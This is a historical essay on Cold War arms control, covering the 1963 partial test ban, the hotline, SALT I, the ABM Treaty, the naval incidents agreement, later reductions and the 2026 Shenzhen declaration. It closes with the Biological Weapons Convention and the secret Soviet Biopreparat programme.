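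Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests was the kind of small unilateral step that begins Osgood's GRIT. The United States gave up little, since it had completed a large series of tests the year before. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and on 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected similar offers in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

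The speech was probably not the only reason Khrushchev changed his mind. Relations between the Soviet Union and China were getting worse, and Averell Harriman, the American envoy, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty that would isolate Beijing as it prepared to test its first bomb. Moscow also feared that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. Kennedy's gesture may still have helped, but these other motives make it hard to know how much.

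### What the negotiators kept and dropped

The Moscow talks began on 15 July. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, first raised a complete ban, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. When they suggested safeguards against spying, he said this was like a cat promising to leave the bacon alone. The negotiators then focused on the three environments in which each side could detect the other's tests from outside. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators finished the text in 12 days.

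Other proposals could have held up the agreement. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The Western envoys said they would have to consult their allies, so the negotiators mentioned the pact only in the final communiqué. The United States wanted to allow nuclear explosions for engineering projects, such as digging canals, but it gave way. Leaving out both subjects kept a dispute about Germany or a new Panama Canal from blocking the test ban.

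Article I of the treaty, as reproduced by the State Historical Society of Iowa, bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. The treaty set up no inspectorate. Another article lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests. The United States, with China in mind, had wanted that clause to mention nuclear explosions by name, but the Soviet Union refused.

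The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs had agreed to support it only on conditions that included continued underground testing and better ways of monitoring other countries' tests. The government kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing in an emergency. That programme had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended it in 1993.

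### The hotline in the war of June 1967

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that operators used it that November to tell Moscow officially of Kennedy's assassination. The leaders first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The State Department's *217. Editorial Note* records that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7.59 that morning. Kosygin wanted a ceasefire and asked President Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had sent a message to the Soviet foreign minister two and a half hours earlier. Johnson replied to Kosygin within about an hour, and the two leaders exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June.

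The hotline was most clearly useful when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, on 8 June. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake their purpose. The official history says the hotline prevented possible misunderstanding of American naval movements and "has proved its worth".

Simon and Simon are more critical of the hotline. In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, they find that it was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and works less well when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. They also argue that Moscow used it much more broadly than its founders had intended because Moscow attached no special diplomatic importance to it. The line was better suited to warnings about aircraft, which only need to arrive quickly, than to ceasefire terms, which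 involve other governments and take time to discuss. Both superpowers evidently still valued it, since they used it again in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

### Fewer tests in the air, more underground

The table shows American and Soviet tests in round numbers, based on lists that the American and Russian governments published after the Cold War. It leaves out tests the United States conducted jointly with Britain.

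| Country and environment | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States: atmosphere, space and under water | 215 | 0 |
| United States: underground | 115 | 700 |
| Soviet Union: atmosphere, space and under water | 220 | 0 |
| Soviet Union: underground | 2 | 495 |

The world's average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at more than 0.1 millisieverts a year, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation, and had dropped to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because fallout would have dropped from the peak after the tests of 1961 and 1962 during any long pause. But the moratorium had shown how suddenly a pause could end, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs were still calling for tests "in all environments". An American study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have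 caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success.

France and China refused to sign and saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. Kennedy told President de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives to French atmospheric tests, but de Gaulle refused help that came with conditions on how France could use its weapons. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric testing until 1980. Kennedy had hoped to use the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it failed to stop the French and Chinese programmes, which were the clearest tests of that hope.

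The treaty also did not eliminate fallout from American and Soviet tests. Some underground explosions vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders (National Security Archive, 2013). This may have breached Article I, but the two governments had an understanding that spared both of them public criticism. Their tolerance probably helped the treaty survive. It also gave each government less reason to fear the consequences of an accidental breach.

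The table supports the objection that testing simply moved underground. The United States held about 18 tests a year from 1945 until the treaty, and about 24 a year from then until its last test in 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 16 a year to 18. The United States expected this displacement. McNamara advised Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let American underground testing continue without worry about Soviet cheating. The Nuclear Museum quotes a State Department judgement that the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

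Moving nuclear tests underground greatly reduced the danger to people living downwind, but it did not make the resulting weapons any less dangerous. Underground tests also cost more, and the historian Richard Rhodes, whom the museum cites, thinks this slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In early 1963, experts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that even a complete ban would do much to stop new states from acquiring the bomb, but they thought it would make other measures easier to negotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, followed in 1968. That sequence fits the experts' forecast, but it does not prove that the test ban made the later treaty possible.

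### Whether the partial ban delayed a complete one

A second objection is that ending visible fallout removed the public pressure for a complete ban. The moratorium offers some support for this, since public opinion helped keep American underground tests suspended for nearly three years, even though the Pentagon wanted to resume them and nobody could verify Soviet compliance. After 1963 underground tests became routine, and the major testing powers did not all stop at the same time again until the 1990s.

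Some early supporters of a partial ban also wanted to avoid a complete one. John McCone, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had argued in 1959 for banning atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, warned that permitting any testing would give would-be nuclear powers a loophole. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs made underground testing a condition of their support. Ratification therefore required a stronger commitment to underground testing, which a complete ban would have to stop.

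But public pressure at its strongest had already failed to produce a complete ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, and a treaty without them had little chance in the Senate, so rejecting the partial treaty would not have produced a complete one then. Rejection might have kept the public angry, perhaps long enough to force a better agreement once seismology improved, but it would also have left both countries free to resume testing in the air. The objection therefore concerns what might have happened in the later 1960s and the 1970s, and we have no good way to measure how much pressure the treaty removed.

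Governments slowly returned to the subject. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Brown had suggested a threshold of 100 or 150 kilotons in 1959. Even this modest treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on stronger verification. American officials had not given up on a complete ban. In a July 1978 letter, published by the National Security Archive, the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency told President Carter that a complete ban was central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

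The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, came 33 years after the partial treaty. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the required consensus, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, 2026). It is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

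Nuclear testing has fallen sharply since the treaty. Countries conducted more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea. National moratoria that began before the treaty account for part of the drop, so the treaty's own effect is hard to isolate.

Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis". According to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), a Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation overseeing the comprehensive test ban treaty, says its sensors can detect even a relatively small nuclear test anywhere in the world. Detection is far better than it was in 1963, but the largest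 nuclear powers still rely on moratoria that any of them can end, as Khrushchev did in 1961.

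## The Moscow agreements of 1972 on missiles and naval incidents

In May 1972, nine years after the partial test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements at a summit in Moscow. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no expiry date, banned almost all defences against such missiles. The Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the open ocean.

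The two missile agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. The United States had stopped adding long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) argues that the Vietnam War had left Washington without the money for a faster arms race.

President Nixon first tried linkage, telling the Soviet ambassador in February 1969 that arms talks would depend on progress in other areas, by which he chiefly meant Soviet help in ending the war in Vietnam. Moscow supplied North Vietnam with weapons but had little influence over its negotiating position, so it could not have delivered much. Nixon eventually signed the agreements while the war was escalating.

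### The freeze on launchers

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives no number for land-based missiles. It bans new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972 but lets each side finish those under construction. The usual figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers, found in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, is an American count. Kieninger gives 1,607.

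| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A government could exceed the number of submarine launchers it had at signing only by dismantling one older launcher for each new one. The combined totals of land and submarine launchers therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

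Each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide launchers. Officials from both countries dealt with complaints in private through a Standing Consultative Commission. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches. Moscow had told the commission that these were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually agreed.

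A more serious dispute concerned the agreement's ban on converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, because Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy". The Americans put their own definition on record and hoped Moscow would respect it. The Soviet Union later deployed 360 SS-19 missiles, which were much larger than the ones they replaced and carried up to six warheads each. This did not violate the agreement, although it went against the American statement.

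Critics in the United States asked why the Soviet Union should have more launchers. The freeze left out bombers, in which the United States was far ahead, and it put no limit on warheads. The United States also gave up little, since it had no plans to build more launchers in those five years. According to the American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones by 1977, instead of the 62 allowed. The administration had reason to prefer a high projection because it was defending its agreement.

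### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States began testing them in 1968. MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm Soviet missile defences with too many warheads to shoot down.

MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 200 and keeps 800 in reserve. Each government then has reason to fear that it will lose its land-based missiles if it waits.

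In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed a "Stop-Where-We-Are" agreement that would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to put the proposal to the Soviet Union.

Congress was less enthusiastic about the new weapons. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for both countries to suspend deployment of strategic weapons. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with on-site inspection. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger added this condition so that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union made a counter-offer to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which it needed to catch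 up. Neither side pressed the matter further.

Kissinger gave a different account in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded US programme to counter the Soviet build-up, that American officials doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten theirs, and that the Soviets ignored American hints about a ban. The records Kieninger cites make the last claim hard to accept for the opening round, since Nixon had denied his delegation permission even to explore Soviet views. But nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to a ban, and a ban on testing in 1970 would have left the United States with a partly tested weapon and the Soviet Union with none.

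A limit on launchers was also the easiest to verify, although by 1972 launchers were no longer the most important part of the problem. A satellite could photograph a silo or a submarine under construction but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone. Flight tests were visible from outside, so a test ban would have been easier to check than a cap on warheads, but it had to come before the tests were finished.

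### Warheads under the freeze

The table adds up the land-based and submarine missiles in Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*. The Soviet figures for 1980 and 1981 come from an earlier edition, Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*. All figures are year-end estimates and exclude bombers. The Soviet figures include some launchers on old diesel submarines that the freeze did not cover.

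| Year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1971 | 1,710 | 3,108 | 1,918 | 1,873 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1973 | 1,710 | 5,380 | 2,182 | 2,143 |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 5,768 | 2,266 | 2,227 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
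| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 2,400 | 4,948 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |
| 1981 | 1,590 | 7,120 | 2,436 | 7,728 |

In the five years after 1972, the two countries' launchers increased by 9 per cent and their missile warheads by 77 per cent. The Pentagon's estimates for the two arsenals as a whole, including bombers, were lower than Norris and Cochran's, but they also rose. The Pentagon estimated 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 8,400 and 3,300 in September 1977.

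The growth in missile warheads during the freeze is the clearest evidence of displacement in the nuclear record, although it doesn't show that the freeze caused the growth. The United States had put its first MIRVs on alert in August 1970, and its missile warheads more than doubled in the two years before the freeze began, then increased more slowly. The freeze did add some pressure for new weapons, because the Pentagon asked for faster work on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber in return for supporting the agreement, much as the Joint Chiefs had asked for underground testing in 1963.

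The limit on launchers had some effect. The number of Soviet missile launchers grew by about 260 a year from 1969 to 1972 and by about 70 a year over the next five years. Each additional launcher could eventually have carried several warheads, so the number of warheads might have been even higher without the freeze.

Nixon and Kissinger expected the displacement to work in their favour. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement "confined the competition" to technology, where the United States was ahead, and that the American lead in warheads would last for the agreement's five-year term. The lead did last that long, but the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. By the end of 1981 it had more missile warheads than the United States, although bombers kept the overall American total higher.

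Smith's agency had anticipated this in 1969, when it calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 warheads by 1978. Norris and Cochran estimate that all Soviet land-based missiles together carried 3,218 warheads at the end of 1978.

### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. By then, giving up the second site was a small concession. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that Moscow did not want a second site to protect its missiles, and Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States shut down its site in North Dakota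 in February 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

The treaty limited missile defences because a country facing them was expected to build more missiles to get past them. Those limits removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but the United States deployed MIRVs anyway. The United States also warned that it might withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The deadline passed in 1977 without an agreement, but it stayed in the treaty.

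In mid-1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could also help guide interceptors. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation in January 1984, and the Soviet Union made its own accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

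The consultative commission could not settle the dispute. In 1987 Moscow let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and it later stopped construction. In September 1989 it promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the armed forces had chosen the site to avoid the cost of building in the far north.

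The United States stayed in the treaty after the breach and said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic arms until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. This gave Moscow a reason to comply, but the correction still took six years and a change of Soviet leader. The delay did limited military harm because the radar never operated.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the treaty allowed, and the United States left in June 2002. He wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against smaller states such as North Korea. No Russian violation prompted the decision. An agreement can end because one side's priorities change, as also happened when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

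The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had not entered into force. START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Moscow wanted to keep multiple warheads to get through the other side's defences, the same reason Washington had wanted them in the 1960s.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some captains tried to force the other side's ships off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970.

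The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and not to manoeuvre through the other side's formations. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them. Captains use agreed flag, light and radio signals to warn of activities such as aircraft launches or submarine exercises nearby. Each government gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

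Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans objected and the agreement contains none. It also does not limit what either navy may own or where it may sail on the high seas. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect civilian ships.

Naval officers from the two countries meet each year to review the past year's incidents using photographs and ships' logs. Between meetings, they send complaints through naval attachés rather than political leaders. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States cut many other contacts.

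American officials counted more than 100 naval incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. These are rough figures from one side, and there is no consistent annual series to check them against. The rules and the reviews probably deserve much of the credit for the decline. Better relations might explain a fall in the early 1970s, but 1983 was one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and by then the Soviet navy was larger and sailed further from home.

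The 1972 naval agreement did not prevent every clash. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters, a question the 1972 agreement did not address. They settled it in a separate agreement the next year.

The naval agreement avoided SALT's difficulties because captains could see breaches for themselves without learning anything secret about the other ship. Both sides also gained immediately from not losing ships and crews by accident. But the two navies kept competing as before.

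### From the freeze to actual reductions

The preamble to SALT I presented it as a first step towards further limits. Those limits arrived slowly.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | Launchers frozen at existing levels | Expired in 1977; both sides kept observing it |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, later 2,250 | Never ratified; largely observed until 1986 |
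| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Never in force |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II. It included equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers and 1,320 systems with MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Congress had insisted on equal numbers after the criticism of SALT I. The ceiling on MIRVs required no cuts from the United States, which then planned to have about 1,050 such missiles (550 on land and 496 on submarines).

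The Senate never approved SALT II, but its limits still had some effect. In 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine to stay within the MIRV ceiling. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, at ten for the largest. American intelligence had once projected as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, but Norris and colleagues put the number in 1986 at 6,420. The projection may have been too high, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the cap.

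American strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from 7,900 at the end of 1972 to a peak of about 13,200 in 1987. Soviet warheads rose from about 2,550 to a peak of about 11,500 in 1989, according to the later estimates in Norris and Cochran (1997), *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*. The first treaty to require large cuts in strategic warheads came 19 years after SALT I. In 1996 Russia still had about 7,250, nearly three times the Soviet total at the time of the freeze.

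The later reductions were very large, but changes in counting rules make them hard to measure exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018) gives the United States more than 12,000 deployed warheads in 1990 and 5,916 in July 2009. The government reported 1,968 that December, mainly because it had counted differently. START I assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, while the December figure included only operationally deployed warheads. The 2019 edition gives an American total of 1,365 for March 2019. The real figure was somewhat higher, because New START counts each bomber as one warhead however many it can carry.

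Staged engagement contributed to this result. Years of SALT talks produced agreed definitions, a working commission and a rule against interfering with satellites, and START I added detailed inspections that Moscow would not have accepted in 1972. But the cuts began only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and the Cold War was ending. Some of the quickest steps did not need a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered all 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and the air force carried out the order by the next day.

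### The end of New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Trump said that he and Xi favoured guardrails for AI. Putin said that nobody would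 be forced to comply with the declaration, and China's foreign minister said that working-level officials would stay in touch.

The sentence about nuclear war comes from a November 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says that it helped lead to the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the new version as a recycled vow. The circumstances support Croucher's view. In 1985 American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva to discuss specific weapons, but no such talks were taking place in 2026. The five recognised nuclear powers had also issued the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

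China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Outside estimates in 2025 put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, counting those in storage. An equal ceiling at New START's level would let China more than double its arsenal, and a freeze at existing levels would make its inferiority permanent.

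The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1964, when it rejected an American proposal for a freeze on missiles. It then had about 250 long-range launchers on land and at sea, and the United States had 1,227. Inspections were one obstacle, but Moscow accepted a freeze only in 1972, when it had more launchers than the United States. If China is also waiting until it catches up, the Shenzhen dialogue could produce hotlines or notices of missile tests long before it produces a limit on warheads.

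## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but gives nobody the power to inspect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, about six weeks before the Moscow summit. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Critics of arms control cite the case as proof that a hostile state will sign and cheat while honest states disarm.

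The convention bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The same ban covers weapons designed to deliver them. A government may still keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, so a laboratory's legality can depend on what its staff intend.

### Separating germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states own them. In the 1960s, diplomats tried to negotiate a joint ban on both, but the talks stalled, partly because armed forces valued chemical weapons more than biological ones. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological warfare in a 1968 working paper. *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the convention's promise of help for a country under biological attack to that paper. According to Hansard,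 the record of the British Parliament, the government thought it was "more likely to make progress" if it took the two subjects separately, and it considered biological weapons the more urgent problem. Its draft treaty committed the parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

Leitenberg records in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons until 1971. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological programme on 25 November 1969, without asking for anything in return. He limited biological research to defensive work, such as vaccines, but he kept chemical weapons and promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. American officials had concluded that germ weapons had little military value. Reporters watched the disposal of the stocks.

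The convention has no inspectors partly because the Soviet Union still refused foreign inspection on its territory. The United States had little reason to insist, since it was giving up nothing it wanted to keep. Inspection would also have been difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in their dead zone. Britain's draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks, but the final text sends complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

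### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that, according to one of its former scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts much of the blame on Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on Soviet biology. Few Soviet microbiologists understood modern genetics.

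Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted to catch up with the West and thought the government would pay for this only if he offered it a weapon. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum on using the new biotechnology for biological warfare. Former colleagues recall him saying that nobody would give money for medicine, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, supported him within the armed forces. The government decided on a large new programme between 1969 and 1971, and a secret order of 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, to carry out much of the work.

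Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes the scientists' ambitious aims. Some tried to combine genetic material from different viruses. Others altered the surface of germs so that standard tests would not recognise them. A project called Hunter aimed to create bacteria that would release a virus when the patient received antibiotics. It is less clear how much of this work produced usable weapons. Soviet engineers never finished or tested a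 system for delivering germs with the SS-18, their largest intercontinental missile.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock can catch anthrax naturally. American intelligence looked harder only after British and West German newspapers reported the deaths. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow in 1980 but could not prove them.

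After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian scientists interviewed victims' families and examined tissue that two local pathologists had preserved. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died further along the same line, and shortly before the outbreak a north wind had blown parallel to it. Bad meat would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

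Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an operation about ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. Alibekov confirmed his account after reaching the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered its offensive work to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the programme was ever offensive, and the main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Russia may have kept parts of the programme, but they cannot tell without access.

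### What the United States lost

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes the critics' argument, using the case to warn against signing agreements on AI. It says that countries that complied with the convention restricted their own programmes while the Soviet Union built one "behind the shield of a treaty".

The dates don't fit this account very well. Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before the United States signed the convention, so signing did not make the country give up any weapon it meant to keep. R Street Institute says that the Soviet Union began its secret development immediately after signing, but Moscow already had a programme and had decided to expand it.

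The convention made it harder for the United States to resume making germ weapons, because a president who wanted them would have had to withdraw from it or violate it. The United States seems to have given up little by accepting this limit, since it did not return to germ weapons even after the defectors revealed the Soviet programme. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally gave up more by complying.

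The United States may have lost more in defence. Officials who thought the treaty had dealt with the danger had less reason to stockpile vaccines or search for hidden laboratories. The intelligence record gives this some support. FAS reports that American intelligence on the subject was "relatively thin" before 1972, even poorer in the 1970s and slightly better in the 1980s. Either complacency or tighter Soviet secrecy could explain the drop.

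### Whether the programme needed the treaty

The Soviet programme would probably have existed without the convention, because its supporters had their own reasons for wanting it. Ovchinnikov wanted money for science, and Smirnov wanted to save his programme. The armed forces also worried about China, whose troops they had fought along the border in 1969.

Soviet officials didn't trust Nixon's renunciation either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Some suspected the United States of moving the work to universities and private companies, much as the Soviet Union was hiding its own programme in civilian institutes.

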